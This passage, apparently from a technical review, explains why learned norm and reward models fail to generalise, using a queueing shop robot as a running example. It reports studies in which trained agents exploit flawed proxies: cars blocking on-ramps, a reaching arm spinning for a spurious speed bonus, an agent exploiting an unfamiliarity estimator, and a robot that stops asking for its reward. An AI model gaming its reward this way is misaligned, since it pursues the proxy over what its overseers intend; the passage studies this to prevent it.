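Suppose IRL correctly finds that cutting in is worth −2 points to shoppers overall. If the time saved is worth 3 points, the norm must be worth −5. An observer who thinks the time saved is worth only 1 point will put the norm at −3. Both pairs of values add up to −2 and predict the same behaviour in the recordings, so no test on the old task can reveal the mistake. In a new job where the shortcut is worth 4 points, a robot with the correct norm reward stays in the queue, since 4 − 5 = −1, but one with the mistaken reward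 goes to the front, since 4 − 3 = 1.

The observer can also leave part of the task reward in the norm reward. If shoppers value reaching the counter at 10 points and the observer's task reward includes only 6, the other 4 end up in the norm reward. A robot that reuses this norm reward while mopping the back of the shop will keep drifting towards the counter.

A bad division between the task reward and the norm also distorts the task reward. For example, a reward for fetching milk may include penalties that belong to the norm. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) similarly argues that learned rewards transfer efficiently to new tasks only if the learner handles safety explicitly, instead of folding it into the reward as a penalty.

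Jang, Song and Park (2023), in *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition*, tried to learn from demonstrations how to divide an overall reward into a task reward and a residual. Their algorithm infers the overall reward, and the designer specifies only which features the task reward may use, such as the positions of a tray and its destination. Using those features, the algorithm searches for the task reward whose policy comes closest to the demonstrators' policy, so that the task explains as much of their behaviour as possible. The rest of the overall reward becomes the residual, which the agent reuses with a new task reward.

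In the main test, a simulated robot had to carry an object on a tray without letting it tilt more than 15 degrees. The algorithm learned from 32 demonstrations with a bar-shaped object. Jang and colleagues then tested it in 6,000 environments, half with random start and goal positions, using three types of object. They added 100 environments in which the robot had to follow a wall at a set distance and 100 in which it had to wipe a curved surface with enough pressure.

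The algorithm had the lowest violation rate in all three tasks. With the tray, its success rate reached 89.1%. With unfamiliar objects, its success rate was up to 72% above that of the next best method, the one from the Ant experiment. Several competing methods had performed about equally well with starts and goals like those in the demonstrations, but their success rates dropped sharply when the object changed.

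In 100 simple reaching environments, Jang and colleagues also measured how strongly each method's inferred constraint correlated with the true task reward. The correlation was close to zero for their method and high for the others, so the constraints inferred by the other methods still contained much of the old task. This supports the idea that the failures came from separating the task and the constraint badly, although the reaching environments are different from the tray environment and simpler.

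The way Jang and colleagues reuse the residual also bears on the lower-bound problem. Instead of carrying over a fixed weight, they train on the new task with a multiplier on the residual that rises for as long as violations exceed a threshold, set at the highest level found in the demonstrations. For the shop robot, the multiplier would keep rising until the penalty for a shortcut outweighed the 8 points it gained. The demonstrations therefore define what counts as a violation, and the new task determines how heavy the penalty has to be. The robot with the defibrillator would still wait, however, because the multiplier rises in the same way even when the robot has a good reason to cut in.

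The norm would probably be harder to separate from the task in queueing than in carrying a tray. The task reward could not use tilt, distance from the wall or pressure, so the algorithm could hardly attribute them to the task. In a queue, both the task and the norm concern how close the robot is to the counter, so an algorithm that attributes as much behavior as possible to the task may also attribute some of the norm to it.

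### Limits that belong to the demonstrator

Even with a perfect division, a learned constraint can include the demonstrators' physical limits. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) prove in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* that constraints learned from demonstrations often depend on the dynamics, whereas Liu and colleagues describe the constraint in their shortest-path example as independent of them. The learner marks both the forbidden states and every state from which the demonstrator could no longer avoid them, a set that control engineers call the backward reachable tube. A careful demonstrator never enters this set, so the recordings can't show which of its states are forbidden.

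Shoppers with heavy trolleys don't rush at the queue from a metre away, because they couldn't stop in time. A constraint learned from them would forbid that approach to a light robot that can stop within a few centimetres. Qadri and colleagues found the same pattern with a simulated vehicle that had to avoid a round obstacle. The set of forbidden states learned from a sluggish vehicle was larger than the set learned from an agile one, so an agile robot that inherits the sluggish vehicle's constraint becomes needlessly cautious. Little is lost when a sluggish robot inherits a very agile demonstrator's constraint, since that constraint nearly coincides with the obstacle itself.

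Adding tasks doesn't remove this effect if the same demonstrators perform them all. For future work, Qadri and colleagues suggest collecting demonstrations under different dynamics, learning a constraint from each set, and forbidding only the states that all of the constraints forbid. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), an analysis of robotic manipulation, says that general principles such as treating fragile objects carefully may transfer more readily than spatial limits, which engineers must work out again for the new robot's shape, sensors and load.

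Another recent approach starts from a list of rules and learns which apply to a given task. *A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning* (2026) reports a test with 93 candidate safety rules and 150 combinations of task and scene not seen in training. The model identified the applicable rules better than a search that matched rules to tasks by meaning and returned the same number of rules per query. But the model still found only a limited share of the applicable rules. For the shop robot's mopping job, such a model would have to select the rule about keeping the exit clear, even though the word "mop" doesn't suggest it.

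## States the demonstrations never showed

A new job often takes the robot into parts of the shop that no shopper visited, such as the space behind the counter. Training can also lead it there in its old job, if going there offers a shortcut. The norm model still returns a score in these places, but no recording supports it.

### Why violations are missing from the data

Recordings of shoppers who respect the queue contain few or no violations. Near-violations are rare too, because people stand well back from the gap at the bend to avoid seeming to want it. Careful demonstrators also never enter the states that Qadri and colleagues described, in which a violation can no longer be avoided.

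A learner then fits the norm model to the states that the shoppers visited. This corrects the model's mistakes in those states, but its score for any other state depends on which visited states that state resembles. If the robot's sensor readings in the gap are close to its readings behind the last shopper, the model will give the gap a good score. Extrapolation like this is often right, and a learned model would be useless without it, but when it is wrong, the mistake can't be detected from the recordings.

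The task reward also pulls the robot away from the recorded states. The robot loses 0.1 points per step, so training favours short routes, and many of the shortest run through places that shoppers avoided because of the norm. If the model is too strict about such a place, the robot loses a little time on a longer route, whereas if it is too lenient, the robot gains a shortcut.

Training therefore steers the robot toward violations that the model wrongly approves. Suppose 1,000 possible routes involve pushing in, and the model wrongly approves ten of them. A robot that picked one of these 1,000 routes at random would take an approved one 1% of the time. But if one of the ten is also the fastest of all approved routes to the counter, a trained robot will take it on every delivery.

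### A bound on the norm error

Let e(s) be the norm model's error in state s, for example 1 if it misjudges the state and 0 if it doesn't. Let d_D(s) be the share of their time that the demonstrators spend in s, and d_π(s) the share that the trained robot spends there. Then

Σ d_π(s) e(s) ≤ max_s [d_π(s) / d_D(s)] · Σ d_D(s) e(s).

The robot's average error is at most the demonstrators' average error times the largest value of d_π(s)/d_D(s), the ratio of the two state distributions. This follows from writing each d_π(s) as the ratio times d_D(s), then replacing every ratio with the largest one. Jiang and Xie (2025) give a general version of this inequality in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* and use it to analyse how well an agent can learn from recorded data.

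Suppose the model misjudges 0.1% of the shoppers' steps, which would look excellent in a held-out test. If the robot visits some state 500 times as often as the shoppers did, the bound allows the model an error of 50% on the robot's steps. The error can be that large. Shoppers might spend 0.1% of their steps in the gap at the bend, while the robot parks there for half of its steps. A model that is wrong only about the gap would then misjudge 0.1% of the shoppers' steps and 50% of the robot's. If the model's mistakes were spread evenly over all states, its error on the robot's steps would start at only 0.1%, but it would be unlikely to stay that low, because training steers the robot towards mistakes that increase its reward.

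If the shoppers never entered the gap, the ratio is infinite and there is no bound. The model could then match every recording perfectly and still be wrong at every step the robot takes. More recordings of the same kind wouldn't help, since they would still leave the gap out.

For a norm reward, these errors also add up over time. The error in the robot's return is the average error per step divided by 1 − γ, so with γ = 0.9, overrating the robot's conduct by 0.5 points per step inflates its return by 5 points. Theorems about reward recovery also rely on coverage. For example, the bound in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) depends on how well the observed behaviour covers the relevant states and actions.

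Counting visits to individual states can be too strict a way to measure coverage. Jiang and Xie also consider errors that are weighted sums of features, for which the data only has to vary in the same feature directions as the robot's experience. The bound can then be finite even for states that nobody visited. If the norm concerns the distance to the last shopper, and the recordings include distances from half a metre to three metres, the robot doesn't need to have seen this particular freezer.

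The feature that defines a violation often never varies in the demonstrations. The number of people overtaken is zero in every recording of an orderly queue, so a model fitted to those recordings alone learns nothing about how much to penalize overtaking one person or two. IRL does a little better, because a demonstrator's refusal to take a shortcut puts a lower bound on the penalty.

### What optimisation does to a good proxy

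*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) studies rewards that match the true reward well on ordinary behaviour but stop matching it after training. In one simulation, a few self-driving cars share a motorway with human drivers. The true reward is minus the total commuting time, and the training reward is the average speed, which correlates with the true reward in normal driving. But the trained cars blocked the on-ramps, so the motorway traffic flowed freely while the cars on the ramps stood still. Their true reward was −57.38 thousand, against −2.28 thousand for ordinary driving. Human drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp indefinitely, so ordinary driving did not show that the two rewards could diverge in this way.

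The researchers wrote most of these rewards by hand, but they argue that their definition covers learned rewards too. They assume that the training reward has a correlation of r with the true reward on the steps of a base policy, such as the shoppers' behaviour. Measuring both rewards in standard deviations on those steps, they prove that

true improvement ≥ (1/r) · (improvement on the training reward − √((1 − r²) · χ²)).

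Here χ² is the average of the state-action ratio d_π/d_D over the trained agent's own steps, minus 1. The theorem covers only agents that stay within the state-action pairs the base policy visits.

A robot that spends half its steps in the gap has a χ² of about 249 (treating the gap and the rest of the shop as two cases). With a correlation of 0.9, its training reward must rise by more than 6.9 standard deviations before the theorem guarantees any true improvement. If the robot spends only 1% of its steps in the gap, χ² is about 0.08 and a rise of 0.12 standard deviations is enough.

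Laidlaw and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty that grows with χ². The comparison should cover the states an agent reaches as well as its actions. In a simulation of insulin dosing, an agent that kept its actions close to the base policy scored −74.8, slightly worse than the base policy's −72.6, because small changes in dose led to unhealthy glucose levels. An agent that kept both its states and its actions close scored −47.6, not far from the −43.4 of an agent trained on the true reward. Similarly, a robot that at every step edges forward slightly sooner than a shopper would may end up at the front of the queue.

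Staying close to the base policy also limits how much the agent can improve. In a simulation of pandemic policy, the base policy scored −12.26, the best of these methods scored −10.24, and training on the true reward scored −2.65. The penalty prevented disaster, but the agent missed about four-fifths of the possible gain.

### Inverse reward design

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives an early and clear account of the unseen-state problem. In its example, an engineer named Alice writes a reward for a robot that must reach a target quickly, preferably on dirt rather than grass. She considers only those two terrains, so her reward doesn't sensibly cover lava. The robot later encounters lava and drives into it.

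Their solution is to treat Alice's reward as evidence of what she wants, and to interpret it in light of the environment she designed it for. They assume that she is more likely to choose a reward if it leads to good behaviour there. If w is the list of weights in her true reward and w̃ the list she wrote down, the probability that she writes w̃ is proportional to

exp(β · E[w · φ]),

where φ counts the features that the robot meets when it follows w̃ in the training environment, and β measures how good Alice is at designing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for every possible w. The training environment contains no lava, so the weight on lava makes no difference to the robot's behaviour there, and Alice's reward carries no information about it. The robot is left with whatever range of lava weights it considered possible at the start.

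The robot then samples reward functions from this distribution and plans for the worst one at each step. If the sampled weights on lava are −10, 0 and 3, it counts lava as −10 and goes around it.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on small maps. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and 5% of the test map was lava. The robot avoided lava when it had a direct indicator for each terrain, and largely avoided it when it received only 50 raw measurements per cell, provided that Alice's reward was a simple function of those measurements. The method worked much less well when a classifier first sorted each cell into dirt, grass or target. Alice's reward was no longer a simple function of the measurements, so the robot had to find a simple reward that matched the resulting behaviour and work out how uncertain that reward was. A robot that took Alice's reward literally also did worse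 with the classifier, because the classifier was fairly likely to label at least one lava cell as the target. A shop robot whose vision system recognises only "queue" and "open floor" could likewise mistake the gap at the bend for open floor.

Planning for the worst case also needs a reference point, because a reward is only good or bad relative to something else. If standing still always counts as zero, a very uncertain robot stays where it is. An uncertain robot instead tries to act as it would have in training if the average behaviour there counts as zero. This second reference point worked best on these maps, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect the right choice to depend on the situation. In a shop, standing still is not always safe, because the robot might be blocking the door.

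### Rewards that stop being visible

Related research assumes that the agent can observe its reward in only some states. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives the example of a human supervisor who hands out rewards and then leaves. The agent no longer receives rewards, but its task is the same. Norms often work this way, since people are expected to respect a queue even when nobody is there to object.

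In *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026) trained a simulated robot to water plants in a room of 10 by 10 cells. It gained 1 point for watering a dry plant, lost 1 for watering a wet one, and lost 0.2 for spilling water on the floor. But it could see these rewards only in the left half of the room. A neural network learned to predict them, and the robot used the predictions everywhere.

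When both halves had the same kind of plant, the robot watered the right half almost as successfully as the left, and the network's prediction error was practically the same in both. In theory the problem has no solution, because the robot can never rule out that watering is bad on the right. It succeeded because the right half followed the same rule as the left and looked much like it.

The researchers then added cacti to the right half and subtracted a point for watering one. The robot never encountered this penalty. It watered the cacti about as often as the plants, although its sensors gave the cacti a different code. During training, the network's error on the left half fell almost to zero while its error on the cacti stayed high, so a test on the left half would have made the model look nearly perfect.

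In a third version, the robot could see the rewards for both plants and cacti in the left half, and the right half also contained unfamiliar plants. The researchers trained 500 reward models, each from a different random starting point. The models' predictions were similar where data was plentiful but varied widely for some unfamiliar plants. The cautious robot repeatedly drew ten models at random and used their lowest prediction. The table shows how often different robots watered each kind of plant per episode.

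| Plant | Single model | Average of the ensemble | Lowest of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, left half | 3.28 | 4.78 | 4.22 |
| Ordinary, right half | 4.13 | 5.45 | 4.77 |
| Unfamiliar, code 1-0-0 | 4.01 | 1.23 | 0.75 |

The unfamiliar plant in the last row had the code 0-1-1, exactly the opposite of a cactus's. Mohammedalamen and Bowling suggest that the single model therefore treated it as a kind of super-plant. Caution reduced the watering of this plant by about four-fifths, but most of the reduction came from averaging the models. Using the lowest of ten instead of the average reduced it further, and also reduced the watering of ordinary plants by about 12%. The single model's figure of 4.01 is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.81 to 8.02.

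The experiment doesn't show that caution would have saved the cacti in the earlier version. Before this experiment, the researchers had moved some cacti into the half where the robot could see the penalty, so it had already learned that watering some plants is bad. In the earlier version, ten separately trained robots watered cacti about as often as plants on average. An ensemble of their reward models would probably have agreed on the wrong answer, so disagreement between models is a useful warning but can miss mistakes they share.

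### The price of caution

Planning for the worst case is a form of *pessimism*, which means lowering an estimate where data is scarce. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual method, which subtracts a penalty that grows with the uncertainty about each state and action. The agent then avoids poorly covered regions even if they are good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that their robot would likewise avoid a pot of gold as carefully as lava.

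A simulation in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) illustrates the trade-off, although it concerns estimates of long-run value, not norms. A method without pessimism scored 24.7%, because it overrated actions missing from the data and chose them. Two pessimistic methods scored about 92%. Imitating the recorded behaviour scored 96.8%, so where demonstrators already do the job well, copying them may be better than optimising cautiously. According to the survey, the right amount of pessimism can differ by orders of magnitude between problems, and too much makes the agent copy the recorded behaviour in most states.

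A pessimistic norm objective forbids anything that nobody did in the demonstrations. This keeps the shop robot out of the gap at the bend, but it also stops the robot from mopping the empty space in front of the queue, as it now has to.

Pessimism also requires the agent to recognise unfamiliar states. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) train agents against the worst reward that still has a given correlation with the training reward. This worst reward can be arbitrarily bad in states that the base policy never visits. They found that agents trained with the earlier method of Laidlaw and colleagues still entered such states, because the network that estimates the ratio d_π/d_D had too little training. Training the network longer sharply reduced these visits. But in two simulations, the network flagged no such states for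 any agent, and the researchers think it may have missed rare ones.

If the designer knows which features matter, the worst case becomes less extreme. Liu, Sun and Zheng also tried restricting the worst case to rewards that are weighted sums of known features. This gave the best results when the features were the right ones, but the advantage shrank when the true reward depended on features the designer had left out.

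### Asking about the states the robot plans to visit

The robot can also show people its planned route and ask whether it is acceptable. Adding these labelled routes to the data limits the ratio in the bound. Suppose a tenth of the labelled steps come from the robot's own plans and the rest from shoppers. Any state the robot visits appears in the data at least a tenth as often as in its plans, so the ratio is at most 10. If the model misjudges 0.1% of this mixed data, its error on the robot's steps is at most 1%, even if its plans pass through places where no shopper went.

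A few questions about the robot's plan can reveal a mistake that thousands of recordings would not. If shoppers spend 0.1% of their time in the gap, about 10 of 10,000 recorded steps will be there. If the robot plans to spend half its steps there, about 50 of 100 questions about randomly chosen steps of its plan will be about the gap.

But the guarantee holds only for the plan that people were asked about. After the model is trained on their answers, further training gives the robot a new plan, which may exploit another mistake, so the questions have to continue until a new plan passes. They should also cover states where the models agree, because if every model rates watering cacti as acceptable, disagreement will never prompt a question about it. The main drawback is how much of people's time this takes. People may also misjudge a clip that leaves out something they would have noticed in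 the shop, and if they have no shared expectation about the case, their answers won't create one.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected follow-up questions to be key to handling badly specified rewards. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) developed this idea, and *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) combines questions with avoiding uncertain states. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proved that, with its own method, an agent optimising the repaired reward does at least as well under the true reward as a reference policy.

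An agent also has less reason to ask questions if asking lowers its score. In another experiment by Mohammedalamen and Bowling, the watering robot could see its reward at any step by giving up 0.2 points. With a learned reward model, it soon stopped asking and still performed almost optimally. A robot that counted every unseen reward as zero kept asking throughout. Stopping was sensible because nothing new ever appeared in the room, but a robot that has learned never to ask also won't ask when it encounters its first cactus.

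### Showing violations and near-violations

A designer can add recordings of people pushing in, labelled as violations, before the robot finds the gap in the queue. The number of people overtaken then varies in the data, so the model can learn how heavily to penalise overtaking. Near-violations also help because they show where the boundary lies. A shopper who steps into the gap, realises it is part of the queue and steps back provides one acceptable and one unacceptable position only a metre apart.

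Even without labels, imperfect demonstrators can show which actions people take at least sometimes. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) combines several demonstrators and requires the learned reward to score an action lower by a fixed margin only if none of them took it. Adding careless shoppers makes this method less strict about harmless behaviour that careful shoppers happened to avoid. But if some of the careless shoppers pushed into the queue, the margin no longer penalises doing so, and the rest of the method has to identify it as wrong.

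Some evidence from outside the study of norms suggests that broad data helps. *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025) trained a pessimistic learner to schedule jobs, and found that data from random schedules could be more useful than data from a good scheduling rule. With narrow data, the learner couldn't tell bad actions from actions it had never seen. But the advantage of random data shrank or reversed when the reward was a poor guide to the real goal. For norms, this means somebody has to judge the random behaviour correctly.

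Real violations annoy or endanger people, so designers will usually have to stage or simulate them. A simulated queue-jumper is cheap, but simulated customers react only in ways the designer thought of. Actors in a closed shop are more realistic but more expensive. Either way, the designer chooses which violations to show, and that choice can mislead the model. As the plant with the opposite code to a cactus suggests, learning that one thing is bad can make a model too confident that something very different is good.

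## Norm models that learn a correlate instead of the norm

Violations that a designer stages or records usually share other features besides the violation. Suppose the queue in the shop always stands along the right wall. People who push in are on the right, and people who keep out of the way walk up the left side. A model that learned "stay near the left wall" would rank nearly all pairs of clips from this shop correctly, although the wall has nothing to do with the norm.

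Being near the left wall is a *spurious correlate*, a feature that correlates with norm-following in the training data but doesn't make behaviour norm-following. Researchers call a model's reliance on such a feature *causal confusion*.

Training can favour the correlate even if the model has access to the right feature. Suppose that in 97% of pairs, the person in the acceptable clip is nearer the left wall. The norm depends on how many waiting people someone overtakes, but to count them the model has to work out who arrived first, and it gets this wrong in 5% of pairs. Distance from the wall is then the more accurate feature, at 97% against 95%. If the two features err independently, even a model that has both should use distance from the wall whenever they disagree. Clips held back from the same recordings have the same pattern, so a test on them also favours distance from the wall.

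In a branch where the queue stands along the left wall, this model ranks pushing in above waiting in almost every pair. Optimisation can break the correlation in the original shop too. If the counter runs the full width of the shop, the robot can drive up the left wall and put its goods on the empty end of the counter, ahead of everyone who is waiting. Training will favour this because it saves time and the model rates it as acceptable.

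### Accurate reward models that produced failing robots

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) tested how much damage such correlates can do in three simulated robot tasks, each with a known true reward. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm moves its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoonful of food to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching, it scratches a spot on a person's arm.

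For each task, they took an agent trained on the true reward and replaced varying shares of its actions with random ones, which gave them 324 runs of very different quality. They compared every run with every other and used the true reward to label the better one, which made 52,326 labelled pairs. A neural network then learned a reward r from the labels, on the usual assumption that a person prefers run B to run A with probability

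exp r(B) / (exp r(A) + exp r(B)).

Finally, they trained new agents on the learned reward and compared them with agents trained on the true reward. The last column of the table shows how the learned reward scored both kinds of agent.

| Task | Accuracy on test pairs | Success rate, learned reward | Success rate, true reward | Learned reward's score for each agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 0.100 | 0.827 | 45.0 against 3.4 |
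| Feeding | 97.6% | 0.603 | 0.990 | 277.2 against 124.0 |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 0.013 | 0.970 | 16.6 against 10.3 |

In every task, the learned reward gave the higher score to the agent that did worse. The new agents had therefore optimised their reward successfully, and they did worse because the reward was wrong. More data helped in Feeding, where success rose from 0.057 with 780 pairs to 0.603 with 52,326, but it made almost no difference in Itch Scratching.

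Tien and colleagues chose these tasks because they show the problem, so the results don't indicate how common it is. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the learned reward was roughly correct with the two larger data sets. The true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the model could observe directly.

### How the wrong features got in

The feeding robot learned the wrong version of a relevant feature. Suppose the model measures the spoon's position relative to the mouth, where −10 is 10 cm in front of it, 0 is at the mouth and +10 is 10 cm behind it. The true reward depends on the absolute distance, so it is highest at 0. In most of the recorded runs, the spoon approached from the front, where the position value rises as the distance shrinks. The network learned to reward a higher value instead of a shorter distance, so the trained robot moved the spoon towards the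 person's head and even behind it.

In Reacher, the problem came from *distractor features*, inputs such as joint angles and joint speeds that don't affect the true reward. Good runs in the data happened to have slightly higher joint speeds, so the network gave speed a small bonus. The trained robot folded its arm and spun as fast as it could, because even a small bonus adds up to a large reward at speeds far above any in the data. Performance improved drastically when Tien and colleagues removed the distractors, and the robot did worse the more of them they left in. Removing distractors didn't help in Feeding, because the model needs the spoon's position.

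Itch Scratching was even harder. A scratch counts only if the tool touches the right place, has moved since the last contact and doesn't press too hard. The network never learned this combination, even with more data, a larger network, error-free labels and no distractors. Performance improved greatly once the researchers added an input indicating whether the robot had just scratched.

### From task rewards to norms

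All of these experiments tested rewards for tasks, and none tested a norm. But the failure needs only labelled comparisons, a correlated feature and an agent that optimises the result, and all three are present with a norm model trained on pairs of queue clips. Pushing into a queue also resembles the scratching task more than the reaching task, because it depends on a combination of facts: who arrived earlier, whether they are still waiting and whether the robot is trying to be served.

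The failures may not be as large when a norm objective is combined with a task reward. The learned reward was the only reward these agents had, so a bonus for spinning could take over their behaviour completely. A norm objective that only subtracts points for violations can't reward a robot for spinning, and the task reward still draws the robot to the counter. But if the objective fails to subtract points at the empty end of the counter, the task reward makes the failure worse by giving the robot a reason to go there.

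### Learning the wrong goal from the right reward

An agent can learn a correlate of its goal even when its reward is correct, a failure called goal misgeneralization. The classic example, which Lauro Langosco and colleagues demonstrated in 2022, comes from CoinRun, a video game in which the agent has to reach a coin. In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) recount that the coin was always on the right during training, so agents could confuse "run to the right" with "get the coin". Similarly, a robot trained with a perfect norm objective in shops where the queue stands on the right may learn only to keep left.

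A model may learn a correlate of the norm even when training includes a few counterexamples. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated mouse that looks for cheese in a maze. The cheese is usually in the top left corner, but in a share α of the training mazes it is somewhere else. If the return in each maze lies between 0 and 1, a mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 1 in each of those mazes, so its average return is at most α below the best possible. In practice, training stops when the average return is within some distance ε of the best possible. If α is no larger than ε, training can stop with a mouse that runs to the corner wherever the cheese is.

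In their experiments, ordinary training produced the wrong goal in two of three environments until about 10% of the mazes were counterexamples. In the third environment, 1% was enough. Langosco's group had found that 2% was enough in a version of CoinRun, so no single percentage seems safe everywhere.

### Which feature wins

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied what agents do when several features fit their training equally well. They trained agents to reach an object, such as a red cross, in small mazes. Both "red" and "cross" predict the reward perfectly, so training doesn't determine whether the agent will choose a red ring or a blue cross. Twelve agents trained on one object each, covering every combination of three colours and four shapes, and another 96 trained on one object and then a second. Brown and Young then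 tested all 108 agents on 276 new pairs of objects, with 100 mazes for each pair.

The agents usually followed shape rather than colour. The cross was the strongest feature, and black, which was also the colour of the maze walls, was the weakest. The agent trained on a red cross mostly went for crosses, but the agent trained on a red diamond went for red objects and only weakly for diamonds.

Early goals also persisted. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still favoured blue objects and diamonds. When the two training objects shared a feature, the agent learned less about the new feature. An agent trained on a red diamond preferred red more strongly after further training on a red cross, but its preference for crosses was much weaker than if it had trained on the red cross alone. Similarly, a robot that has learned to keep left in one branch may learn little about queues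 in another branch where keeping left still works.

The agents' choices were fairly predictable. Brown and Young predicted an agent's preferences from its training history, using a model in which each feature gains value at its own speed and some of that value transfers to other features. They fitted the model's 57 parameters to 298 agents, including some that had trained with a second, worthless object in the maze. With near-ties excluded, the model identified the favoured object in 87.7% of cases, compared with 77.3% for a version that used only the last stage of training. The full model's accuracy was 79.0% when they counted only episodes in which the agent reached one of the objects.

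These percentages come from the agents that Brown and Young used to fit the model, but the model's error was only about 1% higher on agents left out of the fitting, and less than half that of random guessing. However, all the agents had the same small network and training algorithm, and each trained only once. To make a similar prediction for the shop robot, a designer would first have to measure how strongly "near the left wall" competes with "overtakes nobody" in many trained robots.

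### Breaking the correlation in the data

The most direct remedy is to record people in shops where the queue is in a different place. Weakening the correlation is enough. In the example above, the number of people overtaken becomes the better predictor once the wall predicts correctly in fewer than 95% of pairs.

In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on images of a simulated robot that had to handle the larger of two cubes. In each task, the larger cube always had the same colour. When the researchers swapped the colours, the accuracy of a model trained only on picking up cubes fell from 83.3% to 16.7%, and that of a model trained only on pulling cubes fell from 100% to 5.3%. Both scores were far below the 50% expected by chance because the models had learned to judge by colour instead of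 size.

They then trained one model on four tasks together, with the larger cube red in two and blue in the other two. Accuracy after the swap rose to 53.3% for picking and 58.7% for pulling, and was above 80% for the other two tasks. With only two tasks of opposite colours, accuracy on picking stayed at 16.7%, probably because the model also receives a description of the task and can learn "red when picking, blue when pushing". Similarly, a norm model that can recognise which branch it is in could learn a separate shortcut for each branch. Collecting more comparisons with the same correlations did little to improve standard methods.

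Designers can also edit examples instead of collecting new ones. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), a paper on reward models for language models, uses a language model to rewrite an answer to change one relevant quality, such as factual accuracy. For the shop robot, a simulator could replay the same behaviour with the queue moved to the other wall.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried to find counterexamples automatically. Their methods train the mouse more on mazes with high *regret*, where it falls far short of the best possible return. When the cheese was outside the corner in only 1% of mazes, the mouse learned to look for it with every method. However, if the training mazes include no counterexamples, the methods can't find any unless they can create them by editing mazes. In the most complex environment, one method also did worse than ordinary training because it estimated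 regret badly.

The bigger difficulty for norms is that the approach needs a correct reward in the mazes it selects. If the norm model rewards being near the left wall, a high-regret situation is one where the robot has strayed from the left wall, and further training will teach the robot to stay close to that wall more reliably.

### Removing inputs

A designer who suspects that the model has learned the robot's distance from the wall instead of the norm can remove that distance from the inputs. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an experiment of this type, in which a policy receives only 4 relevant features while a standard agent also receives 8 spurious ones. Removing inputs protects against only the correlates that the designer has identified, and the robot may still be able to infer that distance from the camera image.

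Removing too much information from a reward model's input can also make the learned reward fail. In a feeding experiment where Tien and colleagues' learned reward did work, success fell from 0.973 to 0.040 when the reward model's input no longer included the food. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. An agent trained on the true reward reached 0.990 with the same limited observations. A reward model may therefore need information that the policy can do without.

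Other methods leave the inputs alone and remove the nuisance from the model's internal representation. In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025), a second network tries to predict from this representation which objective an example belongs to, and the reward model learns to prevent this. The objective serves as a stand-in for the type of prompt. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) aims to filter out features such as answer length and style. Classifiers that judge written descriptions of conduct have a related weakness, because they can react to the phrasing. But if the queue stands on the right in nearly every recording, a model forced to discard everything related to the wall may also discard much of what it knows about the queue.

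### Asking better questions

Chen and colleagues tested whether a learner can avoid learning correlates by choosing which comparisons to ask people about. They built six small grid tasks with deliberate correlations. In some of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples while it moves and settles when it stops. Good runs go straight to the goal and stop there, so calm water correlates with success. A reward model may therefore learn to reward standing still anywhere.

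Two existing methods for choosing informative pairs were often no better than the standard method, which does not use active questions. Chen and colleagues' method picks the run whose rank would be most informative and places it in a complete ranking, which shows its order relative to every other run there. It had the highest average return in five of the six tasks. In a separate test it failed in 2 of 25 attempts, compared with 6 of 25 for the standard method, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.082). The standard method needed 1,500 comparisons to become as consistent as the new method was with 300 questions.

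All these questions were about existing runs, so they can't separate features that always occur together in those runs. Tien and colleagues also asked about new behaviour. In each of 50 rounds, they took ten runs from the latest policy, compared them with one another and with the old runs, and trained the reward and the policy further. Test error was very low, but the robots still performed poorly. Asking about a robot's own plans helps only if the model learns the right feature from the answers, and this preliminary test suggests it may not.

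They also tried penalising the agent for behaving unlike the training data, using a separate network to estimate how unfamiliar its behaviour was. They didn't update this network while the agent trained. The agent appears to have exploited the network's mistakes as well, and performance became even worse.

### Why held-out accuracy is not enough

If the wall and the norm agree in 97% of the held-out clips, a model that predicts from the wall alone scores 97%. Testing more clips only makes that estimate more precise, and the bound on the norm error does not apply to places where no shopper went.

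Choosing between two models by accuracy can even select the worse one. When Tien and colleagues simulated imperfect human labels, some reward models with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse behaviour than models with 98.5%. They also measured how far learned rewards were from the true reward, using a distance devised by Gleave and colleagues. On the training data for Feeding, a reward learned from noisy labels was closer to the true reward (0.136) than one learned from perfect labels (0.165). On the behaviour of agents trained on these rewards, the noisy-label reward was farther from the true reward (0.164) than the perfect-label one (0.130).

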